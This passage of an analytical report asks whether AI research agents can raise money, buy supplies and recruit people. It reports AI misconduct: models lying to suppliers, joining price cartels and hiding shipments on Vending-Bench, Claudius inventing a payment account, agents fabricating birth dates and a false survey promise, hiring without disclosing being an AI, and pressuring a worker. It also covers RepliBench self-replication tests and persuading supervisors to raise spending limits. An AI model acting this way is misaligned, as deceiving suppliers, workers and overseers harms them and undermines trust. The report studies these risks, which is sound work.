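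A year later, newer models tried again for Doctors Without Borders and raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Most of the 2025 donations came from people following the agents' progress. In 2026 the organisers closed the chat room to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

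The organisers had also limited whom the agents could approach. One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), wrote in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* that their human overseer had forbidden unsolicited outreach to people. The organisers later added a way to request approval for it, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6's summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The summary also says that one human supporter did a lot for the campaign. This person told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do, and complained that the automatic thank-you letters felt like lying because the agents hadn't written them.

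Neither total is a good measure of skill. The 2025 figure includes money from people who enjoyed watching the agents, and the 2026 figure partly reflects what the agents were allowed to do. A better fundraiser under the same ban might not have raised much more. Donors also didn't have to trust an agent with their money, since it went to well-known charities. The agents got none of it, and the organisers supplied their computers, so the campaigns tested persuasion but didn't test whether an agent can pay for its own project.

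### Lyzr's $100 million round

The sums were much larger when Lyzr, a company that sells software for building AI agents, used one of its own to raise money. According to the company's account in Dina (2026), *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, the agent answered questions from more than 130 investors and helped draft dozens of investment memos, which set out why a fund should back a company. Lyzr says this attracted about $400 million of interest for a $100 million round that would value the company at roughly $500 million.

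Lyzr is fairly frank about its staff's role in raising the money. Chowdhry (2026), in *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B*, quotes its announcement: "The agent starts the conversation. People finish it." Reports disagree on whether the round has closed. Dina described it on 9 July as on track but not closed, while Chowdhry wrote two days later that it had closed.

The figures come from Lyzr, for which the fundraising was also an advertisement. Nobody has compared the round with a similar one run by people alone, and investors who express interest haven't yet paid anything. Lyzr was also already in demand. Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026) reports that a smaller round in March, led by the consulting firm Accenture, valued Lyzr at five times its October level. The July round was set to double that valuation. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup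 Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026) describes the agent as handling inbound queries, so at least some of the 130 investors had approached Lyzr. Answering their questions quickly and accurately is useful, but it is much easier than interesting investors in a company they have never heard of.

The case shows that investors will tolerate an agent early in a large deal, but not whether they would have dealt with one that had no company behind it.

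### What an agent borrows from its sponsor

Funders usually pay before the results exist, so they look for signs that the applicant will deliver. A record of finished projects is one of the better signs, and an institution adds some assurance that the equipment exists and that somebody will keep the accounts. Because these signs can mislead, funders also need ways to hold recipients accountable. NIH can withhold future awards from a scientist who breaks its rules, and an investor can ask for a seat on the board. Vishwakarma reports in *No pitch decks. No investor calls* that when Lyzr raised $8 million in an earlier round with an agent's help, a director of Ford Motor Company agreed to join its board.

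An agent raising money for a university or a company can rely on that institution for all of this, which may make a large difference. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) describes an AI avatar that sent donors videos by text and email and helped to bring in $2 million for 50 institutions in less than a year. That is about a thousand times what the AI Village raised in 2025. The avatar did not hide that it was AI, so donors seem not to have minded this much. But the institutions already had donors, so it is unclear how much of the $2 million they would have raised without the avatar.

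An agent could in principle build its own reputation. People could run the same model on hundreds of small projects and publish how many it completed, which would be a fuller record than most scientists have. But models are replaced quickly. Of the four that began the 2025 charity campaign, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained 30 days later, because the organisers kept swapping in newer ones. A funder would have to decide whether the old model's record is evidence of how its replacement will perform. Penalties are even harder to make work, since barring a model from future awards has little effect if its developer is about to retire it. The funder would want to hold a person or an organisation responsible, so the agent would again depend on someone else's reputation.

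### One paragraph of a proposal

Even with a respectable sponsor, somebody has to write the proposal. Suppose the battery group's application contains this invented paragraph:

> Solid electrolytes could make electric cars safer, but most wear out too soon. Ours kept 94% of its conductivity over 200 charges. We think cracks where it meets the electrode cause the remaining loss, because cells we clamped more tightly lost less. We will run twelve cells at three pressures for 1,000 charges and X-ray that boundary every 100 charges. If we find no cracks, the same X-ray data will show whether a new compound has formed there instead. We have built more than 400 cells of this kind, and the university will pay half of the technician's wages.

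Writing the hypothesis about cracks and the plan to test it takes knowledge of chemistry. The writer has to know that pressure should matter if cracks are to blame, and that testing four cells at each pressure will keep one bad seal from spoiling the comparison. Persuasive writing would not win over a panel of chemists if the experiment couldn't tell cracks from a chemical reaction.

The opening about electric cars is chosen to suit the reader. For an agency that supports basic chemistry, the group would probably begin with how lithium ions move through a solid, without changing the cells themselves. Choosing between the openings takes some knowledge of what the panel cares about.

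Two of the sentences need both abilities. The one about finding no cracks answers a question that a sceptical reviewer is bound to ask, but it works only if the X-ray data can settle the matter. The 94% is a laboratory result, but someone also chose to put it near the top. If three other cells had failed in the first week, leaving them out would make the paragraph more persuasive but less honest. The sentence about the 400 cells and the technician's wages takes hardly any writing skill. It describes the group's track record and the university's funding, so an agent without a sponsor could not truthfully write it.

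A winning proposal therefore takes both scientific and persuasive skill, though this paragraph relies more on the science. Persuasion probably matters most among proposals whose science is already sound, and a funder that turns most applicants away receives many of those. As with the synchrotron proposal, persuasion is also the skill that an agent could most easily use for other purposes.

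## Buying compute, materials and services

The battery group uses its grant to rent computing time and buy a lithium salt, among other things. Both purchases go through the same five steps. A software agent could rent the computing time almost alone but would need help buying the salt.

### Two orders

Suppose the group wants to simulate how easily lithium ions move through 200 candidate electrolytes before it makes any of them. Someone has to choose the type of chip, the amount of memory and the number of hours. If each simulation takes six hours on a machine that rents for $3 an hour, the whole set costs $3,600. A bad choice usually costs little, because a run with too little memory crashes within minutes and the group can then rent a bigger machine. Forgetting to switch off a $3-an-hour machine, however, costs more than $2,000 a month.

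Cloud companies publish their prices, and an order this small leaves nothing to negotiate. Opening an account is more awkward. The provider requires a name, phone number and payment card, partly because thieves use stolen cards to rent machines. It may also limit how many powerful chips a new customer can rent. Once the account works, the machines are ready in a minute or two. The group can check them by running a simulation whose result it already knows.

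Suppose a research group needs 50 grams of lithium sulfide, a salt used to make many solid electrolytes. A catalogue might list it as 99.98% pure on a "trace metals basis", which counts only metallic impurities. Powder that has absorbed moisture could carry the same label and still ruin the electrolyte. Whoever writes the order has to know which impurities the figure excludes, and should probably ask for powder packed under argon.

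Several firms sell lithium sulfide, including some resellers who have never inspected it themselves. A careful buyer asks for the batch's test certificate and finds out whether other laboratories have used the supplier. Faster delivery is perhaps the only thing to negotiate. But lithium sulfide gives off a poisonous gas in damp air, and many chemical suppliers sell only to businesses and institutions, so the buyer needs an account in an organisation's name and a suitable delivery address.

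The powder may take weeks to arrive, and then a person has to move it into the glovebox. An X-ray measurement shows whether some of it has turned into another compound. If nobody checks, the group may not notice a problem until its cells perform badly two months later, and it may well blame its recipe rather than the powder.

Compute is the easiest resource for a software agent to buy because everything happens on a computer once the account is open. The agent can rent an hour as a trial, measure the result itself and stop paying when it has finished. It can also use the compute without anyone's help to run simulations or, if it has access to a suitable model, more agents. If it buys a material such as lithium sulfide, it needs someone at the delivery site to handle it.

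### A simulated vending machine

Researchers have tested agents as buyers mostly by having them run small shops, where a bad purchase soon shows up in the accounts. The best-known test is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates prices by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. The score is the final bank balance.

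The second version made the suppliers harder to deal with. Some quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent also has to keep track of what it is doing.

The scores below come from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also reports how the models behaved.

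| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing with other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

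Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from the same family as Grok 4.7, finished with $35. In the simulation, the best models also earn far more than they cost to run: a year of GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, and a year of GPT-6 Sol only $104. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Although no person has been recorded earning that much, the estimate suggests that even GPT-6 Astra makes only about a quarter of what a good strategy could.

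The final balance depends on both buying and selling, so it is a rough measure of either. But Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Buying well therefore seems to explain a good part of the difference between models.

Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, did worse than all five models in the table. It came twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it haggled weakly. It also identified the situation as a test and recalled details of the published paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable took this for a set-up, and it suspected that the firms it dealt with were fake. The firms were fake, so it is hard to tell how much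 of its caution would carry over to a real business.

Several of the other models had no such trouble with haggling, but they lied. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. Its current supplier had already refused to sell at $1.00, but the new supplier matched that price. On another occasion, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these were not memory errors.

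GPT-6 Astra came first and never lied, so an agent can evidently buy well honestly. Astra and Sol differed mostly in what they were inclined to do, because their scores are close. If a laboratory's agent invents a quote and a chemical supplier finds out, the supplier may stop giving the laboratory discounts, which matters because the laboratory will probably want to buy from it again.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

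Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the office's messaging system to talk to customers, who could argue back. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

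Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at pricing. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also passed up an easy profit. When offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind.

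Customers repeatedly talked Claudius into giving discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It claimed to have discussed restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs.

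Anthropic's later report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 took over. The shop expanded to New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a week. Claudius now sourced items reliably and set prices that left a margin. Besides upgrading the model, Anthropic let Claudius always see what it had paid for each item, gave it a web browser for comparing suppliers, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts this last change among the most effective. The earlier bad pricing may therefore have had as much to do with missing records as with a lack of commercial sense.

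The discounts were harder to stop. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset much of the savings. Better instructions later helped, and so did employees getting bored with asking for deals.

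Claudius also continued to believe people too easily. When an employee said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the boss, Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was now chief executive. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An agent with these habits could, when buying laboratory chemicals, accept a reseller's word that a powder was dry.

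In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment system, so Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Andon Labs had a similar arrangement for the seven real vending machines it was running in offices by the summer of 2025. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents chose the suppliers, and the company could help place orders for a fee. These shops therefore tested whether agents could decide what to buy more than whether they could complete the purchase.

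### Fifteen businesses with debit cards

A newer test let agents spend the money themselves. In late November 2026, Andon Labs had three models invent five businesses each and gave them $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages.

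All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money over the 77 hours, from $18 at Exhibit Volume to $503 at Same Day Funeral Programs. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203 on average but made 11 of the 12 sales, and Gemini 4 Neon lost $256.

Fable's losses came largely from advertising, which brought in all of its customers but far too few of them. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Three days is also very little time for a new business to make a profit, so the losses are weaker evidence about the agents' judgment than they first appear. The test is more encouraging about agents' ability to buy things, because those with an account and a card could pay for real services.

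Signing up for those services caused more trouble than paying for them. Some websites asked for a date of birth, which an AI system does not have. Gemini made one up twice. Fable refused, calling a false date "a false statement about identity." GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to websites' terms for the businesses it ran, and asked humans for help 21 times. Fable and Astra could presumably have typed in a date or ticked a box, so they held back because of their views about what they were entitled to do.

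### Proving who the buyer is

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models could get past such obstacles without a sponsor. Its *RepliBench* consists of 20 evaluations of abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. One of the four areas it covers is obtaining the money or compute to run the copies. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

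AISI first tested seven models, counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which resembled those banks run on new customers, though AISI expected later models to do much better.

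In a later update, AISI reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were still best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The 60% figure is an average across all these abilities, so it doesn't measure purchasing alone. AISI also warns that its tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents. But the results support the point about the two orders, that renting a computer mostly requires a software agent to use a website once somebody has opened the account.

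At a university, a member of staff opens the account, passes the identity check and gives the research agent a login with a spending limit, so the agent has no reason to fool the check. The provider knows whom to bill and whom to call if something goes wrong, which is the purpose of the check. Without a sponsor, an honest agent would be stuck at this step however capable it was, because getting past it would take deception, a skill that has nothing to do with research.

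### How laboratories let agents order

Laboratories mostly leave buying to people. In a recent survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit, only 1% of life science professionals said AI had been of value in the "wet lab", where people handle real chemicals and cells. R&D World cites the survey in an article about Benchling, whose software many biologists use to record experiments. Benchling now sells an AI scientist and has added one-click ordering from Twist Bioscience, Adaptyv and Ginkgo Bioworks.

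Benchling's agent designs an experiment, drafts the instructions, and pauses while a human does the bench work. It resumes when the results come back. Ashu Singhal, Benchling's president, compares this to a coding agent waiting for tests to run. He divides experiments into rough thirds: repetitive ones worth automating in-house, ones that make sense to send to a contract laboratory, and one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. Someone on site still has to obtain the materials for the one-off experiments.

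Using a contract laboratory can let a customer place one order for an experiment instead of a dozen orders for supplies. A laboratory that tests proteins all day normally keeps its own stock of common reagents, and its staff vet the suppliers and check the supplies when they arrive. The customer still has to specify the experiment correctly and interpret the data. Singhal says that getting the right inputs to such a laboratory and processing the results is a lot of work, even when the laboratory is very good.

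Approval usually depends on the amount. Universities and companies commonly let a scientist buy cheap supplies with a card and send larger orders to a purchasing office. A one-click order presumably falls under the account holder's existing limit. The shop experiments used simpler rules. Claudius needed a human's agreement to spend anything, while each agent in the December test could spend up to $1,000 without approval. A laboratory could set its limit anywhere between these, and might reasonably allow more for compute than for chemicals. If the limit is low, though, a person who has to approve fifty small orders a day may stop reading them.

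*Agentic Discovery* (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, 2025) lists procuring resources among the jobs that still require human experts, alongside proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. It also predicts that scientists will hand over "resource provisioning", which it classes as a mundane task, like running and monitoring experiments. Unlike procurement, provisioning in computing usually means setting up machines that an organisation already has or has agreed to pay for, so an agent can do it without obtaining anything new. The paper also envisages one agent that would divide shared resources among the others and another that would check that everything the agents did was safe and legal, but both would work with what people had already supplied.

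### How much skill it takes

Premise 3, that obtaining resources takes real skill, is fairly weak for routine purchases. Renting a machine takes little more than an account, and a good battery researcher already knows the chemistry needed to buy lithium sulfide. The only other requirements are record-keeping and a little suspicion, and the second phase of Project Vend suggests that ordinary procedures can handle at least the record-keeping.

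Vending-Bench scores show that some models are much better buyers than others, but getting a good price matters less to a research group than to a shop. A shop lives on the gap between what a can costs and what it sells for, so if it pays a third too much for its stock, it may have no profit left. If the battery group pays a third too much for a $300 jar of powder, it loses $100, much less than the cost of a technician's wasted week. Research groups buy things to use them, so they can afford to haggle badly as long as they get the right goods. For them, the more worrying failures are Claudius's readiness to believe people and Fable's suspicion of everyone, because a buyer has to know which supplier to trust.

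How well a skill carries over to other purposes does not depend on how hard it is. Renting compute takes hardly any skill, but that skill carries over fully, because a rented machine can run a spam campaign as well as a battery simulation. Anthropic made a similar point about its shop, noting that people could finance harmful activities with an agent that reliably earns money. Premise 4 therefore holds for compute even though premise 3 barely does, and the account's spending limit is what stops an agent from renting unlimited compute.

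Scarcity makes buying harder. Tomašev and colleagues mention the rare-earth elements used in strong magnets, whose supply is highly concentrated and exposed to politics. A supplier with more buyers than stock can choose among them, and may not choose the highest bidder. A laboratory might have to offer a long contract, accept a later date or explain why its project deserves the material, much as applicants to a synchrotron must do for its panel. Among the shop experiments, Vending-Bench comes closest to testing this, but its suppliers sell soda and chocolate bars, which the agent can usually buy elsewhere.

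## Recruiting collaborators and negotiating access

Much of what a project needs depends on somebody agreeing to provide it, though money may help. A good technician with three job offers or a supplier with too many buyers might not choose the one who pays most, and the panel that allots X-ray time doesn't take bids.

### What people want in return

Suppose two people apply for the battery group's technician job. One has a certificate in glovebox work, while the other has built cells for four years and can tell from the feel of the press that a pellet is about to crack. The second applicant's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down. Groups often find such people through former colleagues, and wages alone may not attract them. They may also want a longer contract, their names on the papers and a boss who listens.

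Unpublished data are harder to get because few people advertise them. Another group might have tested 60 electrolytes and published the best five. Its notes on the other 55 could save the battery group months of repeating failures. Academics usually get such notes by asking, and the owner usually wants co-authorship and some assurance that nobody will publish first. A company would want a contract and a fee.

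Tomašev and colleagues sketch four levels of access for AI scientists: open databases, data shared within a consortium, company records that outsiders pay to query, and confidential data such as medical records. Ideally, the price of a query would depend on how much the answer reduced the buyer's uncertainty, though they admit this is very hard to estimate beforehand. If an old test result later led to a drug, the result's owner would automatically get a share of the revenue. A revenue share might satisfy a company, but it does little for an academic who wants to publish first.

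Publicly funded synchrotrons generally give beam time free to scientists who will publish the results. A facility wants good papers to show its funders, and users who won't contaminate the equipment. One of its scientists will probably help with the measurements and may expect to be an author. New users often start by joining a group that already has beam time, which means somebody has to vouch for them.

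Psychology and medicine depend on human participants, unlike battery research. An ethics committee normally has to approve the study first, and participants must know what they are agreeing to and be free to leave. Someone filling in a ten-minute online survey mostly wants fair pay, while a patient in a drug trial takes a bigger risk and has to trust the people running it. Tomašev and colleagues list distrust in some communities and distance from trial sites among the barriers to recruiting for trials. AI can search health records for eligible patients, but those patients must still agree to take part.

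### The AI Village looks for volunteers

Later in 2025, after its first charity campaign, the AI Village gave its agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment with human participants. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes the work of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude. They decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations.

The agents' first design had 18 conditions and needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms, experimenters and time slots for it. The agents were also about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they had. The organisers suggested a design that didn't depend on those things and reminded the agents that they could use email, Twitter and human helpers. The organisers also paid $59 a month for a survey account, because the free one allowed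 only ten responses.

AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* includes a timeline by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors. According to the timeline, Twitter had suspended some of the agents' accounts, Reddit blocked them, and Discord stopped them with CAPTCHAs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent personal emails about their research to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and almost nobody responded. A human helper posted the survey on one of the eight Discord servers the agents had in mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a larger email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter.

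The agents ended up with 39 participants but no experimental groups to compare. The survey collected the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition, but none of the agents had built the part that assigned people to conditions.

Finding 39 unpaid volunteers is a decent result, and Tekofsky notes that students make similar mistakes in their first experiments. The models are also more than a year old. Even so, the agents failed to specify what they needed long before they had to earn anyone's trust. More troubling, GPT-5 drafted a survey, never sent, that falsely promised payment and an ethics board. That survey might well have attracted more people than the honest one.

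### Participants to order

An AI system built by Explore Science, an Australian company, had a much easier time because it had funding. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Virtuous Machines* that the system proposed a hypothesis about visual memory, calculated how many participants it needed, and wrote code that set up a draft study on Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. Humans had chosen the tests it could use and obtained ethics approval. They checked the draft and launched it by hand, and two experimenters watched for messages from participants throughout.

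Of the 288 people who took part, 277 gave usable data. The participants cost about $4,500 in total, while running the system cost an average of $114 per study. The system then wrote two more papers from the same data. It correctly calculated that one of them needed 566 participants, roughly twice as many as it had, but went ahead without recruiting more.

By 2026, agents were launching studies themselves. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a Stanford system that ran nine experiments on Prolific with 359 participants. Participants saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. After each experiment, agents criticised and revised the current theories, and the system picked new sequences for which those theories predicted different choices. Each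 of the three runs produced a theory that explained people's choices better than the four published theories the system started with.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) did something similar at Princeton in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, with 250 participants in ten online studies of how people choose between products. In both projects, people supplied the basic task and the agents varied its contents.

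Recruiting real participants for these published experiments took almost no persuasion. Prolific had already signed people up and arranged a way to pay them, so recruiting meant buying a service. In *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, a marketing piece for Prolific, Denison (2026) says the company found more than 76,000 participants for one client's nine-week study of AI persuasion. An agent with a funded account and an approved study can presumably use the same service, but it still needs a person or an institution to get the approval.

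### Plenty of workers, little work

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent can search for workers by skill and location, post a paid task and release the money when it is done. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's later count as more than 776,000 sign-ups, but the lawyer who wrote it had signed up mostly out of curiosity, so the count is weak evidence of how many people are working.

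In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, outside researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) reported far fewer jobs than workers. The 303 listings they collected on 20 February had drawn 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people. Requesters had filled only about 300 of those places. A third of the listings came through software channels instead of the ordinary web page, but this doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because people can use those channels too. Workers couldn't tell whether a listing came from an AI, since the site labelled nearly every requester as human.

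By the end of May, more listings carried an agent's or bot's label. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Excluding advertisements and similar posts left 779 real tasks, 72 of them from requesters labelled as agents or bots. Thirty of the 72 were research fieldwork, a much larger share than among human-labelled listings, so someone seems to be trying to use the site for research. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 display names, one of which posted half the tasks, and nobody had verified the labels.

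The audit mainly covered what workers must do to prove they have finished. An agent that pays someone to visit a shop can't check the result in person, so the fifth step of the acquisition, checking what arrives, falls largely on the worker. Of the agent-labelled listings, 57% asked for photographs, compared with 35% of the human-labelled ones. But YeckehZaare says the audit doesn't confirm a difference in any single requirement, because the statistical tests for individual requirements can be unreliable.

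Workers also have reasons to be wary. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises two days that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent on the site. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours.

For a laboratory, finding applicants is easier than putting them to work. Most of these tasks need no training, but someone hired through a website can't start work in a glovebox right away. Somebody would have to check the person's experience, teach them the safety rules and take responsibility if they got hurt.

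### Agents that hire staff

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has let AI agents hire people for real jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent running a café for the company advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the offers. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers without telling applicants that it was an AI. According to AI Directory, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a company credit card, advertised on the job site Indeed and found painters through Yelp.

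Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves at the shop. One of the two workers, Felix Johnson, told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI job scams and was "very surprised" after the interview. How much Luna did alone is harder to establish. *On Running a Real Business*, the company's own account of its shop experiment, written in Luna's name, says that no human approved Luna's changes to the staff's schedules and that Luna could technically fire someone.

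Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. An agent isn't a legal person and can't sign an employment contract, so some arrangement like this is unavoidable. It also means the applicants were trusting an ordinary company to provide an ordinary job. Nobody has shown that an agent could persuade an experienced technician to leave a secure post to work for an agent with no company behind it, and it is hard to see why the technician would agree.

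### Bargaining under test conditions

Researchers can measure bargaining more precisely than hiring. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared humans, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate their moves from probabilities) in the same trading game. The main measure was surplus, the total value players gained by trading. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and rejected many offers. Humans made concessions partly out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Overall surplus could be similar despite these differences, so a high surplus doesn't prove that a model bargained well.

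Accepting most offers is a minor mistake in a game, but in a collaboration it might mean giving first authorship to the first person who asks.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce looked for the cause in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). Their models bargained over several issues at once, and some were given information about what the other side cared about. Those models built an accurate picture of the other side's priorities early on, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. Suppose a facility's scientist badly wants to be an author, and the battery group badly wants its X-ray time in March. A good negotiator would offer authorship in exchange for the March slot. The models often made this kind of offer without asking for what they wanted in return. The final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers.

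Language models respond to some pressures when they negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between models from three companies. The models took about 4.1 rounds on average in one set of 540 where delay carried no penalty, and about 3.3 in another set of 540 where each extra round made the deal worth less.

All three studies had models bargain over terms in a made-up deal. Newer models may well do better, since the strongest ones on Vending-Bench haggle persistently. The larger limitation is that no one in these games could refuse on principle to deal with an AI or ask others about its reputation, while the owner of the 55 failed electrolytes can do both.

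### Recruiting other agents

An agent that can't interest people in its project can start more agents, which need only compute, not credit. This works well for analysis, programming and criticism, as the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem demonstrated, but it meets few of the needs described above. A second copy of a model adds no knowledge about pellets, and it can't do physical work unless somebody has connected it to a robot. Another institution's agent may have access to unpublished data or an instrument, but the institution decides whether to share them, so the first agent still has to negotiate for access.

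Researchers can simulate human participants instead of recruiting them, which is tempting because simulated participants need no consent form and never drop out. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business built a simulated social network of 20,000 AI agents so that they could run as many variations as they liked on a Facebook experiment from the 2010 American election. Jagadish and colleagues tested their system on simulated choices before they paid any human participants. But someone has to check that simulated participants behave like people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) does this by rebuilding published studies and comparing the simulated results with the human ones, so it still depends on earlier studies with human participants. Researchers most want participants when they are studying a new question, for which there may be no human results to compare with.

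### Whether influence is the most worrying skill

Recruiting is arguably more worrying than fundraising or buying. A card with a $1,000 limit can't be used to spend more than $1,000, however well its holder writes, but a persuasive agent might get the person who set the limit to raise it. This is why persuasion aimed at an agent's own supervisors is the most serious version of the problem. A scientist who agrees to help also brings a staff badge, a purchasing account and a good reputation, so an agent that recruits the scientist may not need money or permission of its own.

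People cannot always tell when this is happening. A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which Prolific summarises, found that people rated flattering AI models as better and more trustworthy, even though the flattery made them more dependent on the AI and less considerate of others. A supervisor's feeling that an agent is reliable is therefore a weak safeguard against this.

The reply is that science consists largely of people asking each other for things. Grant proposals, consent forms and emails requesting data are all meant to influence the reader, and people accept this as long as the reader knows who is asking, gets a true account and can refuse without trouble. On this view, Claude Opus 4.1's emails to the professors were acceptable, since the professors were free to ignore them and did. GPT-5's draft survey was not acceptable, because GPT-5 lied in it. Luna left out something that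 many applicants would have wanted to know, and Adi made it inconvenient to refuse.

Current research agents may ask for too little. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5-mini ten full research tasks and encouraged it to ask a user questions. It asked one question in total. When it lacked something important, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When it was told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24, but the "user" was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the answers could hardly have helped. An agent that stopped and said it needed 566 participants would be easier to supervise than one that went ahead with 288 without saying so.

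The reply is convincing about how an agent should behave, but it doesn't remove the carry-over in premise 4, because whoever can write an honest request that appeals to a busy professor can probably write a dishonest one. Premise 3 also holds more firmly here than for buying salt, at least when no website or employer has done the persuading beforehand. Ethics committees already enforce openness towards people who take part in experiments, but usually no such committee checks what an agent has told a technician or the owner of unpublished data.

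## Whether the skill to get resources comes with the skill to do research

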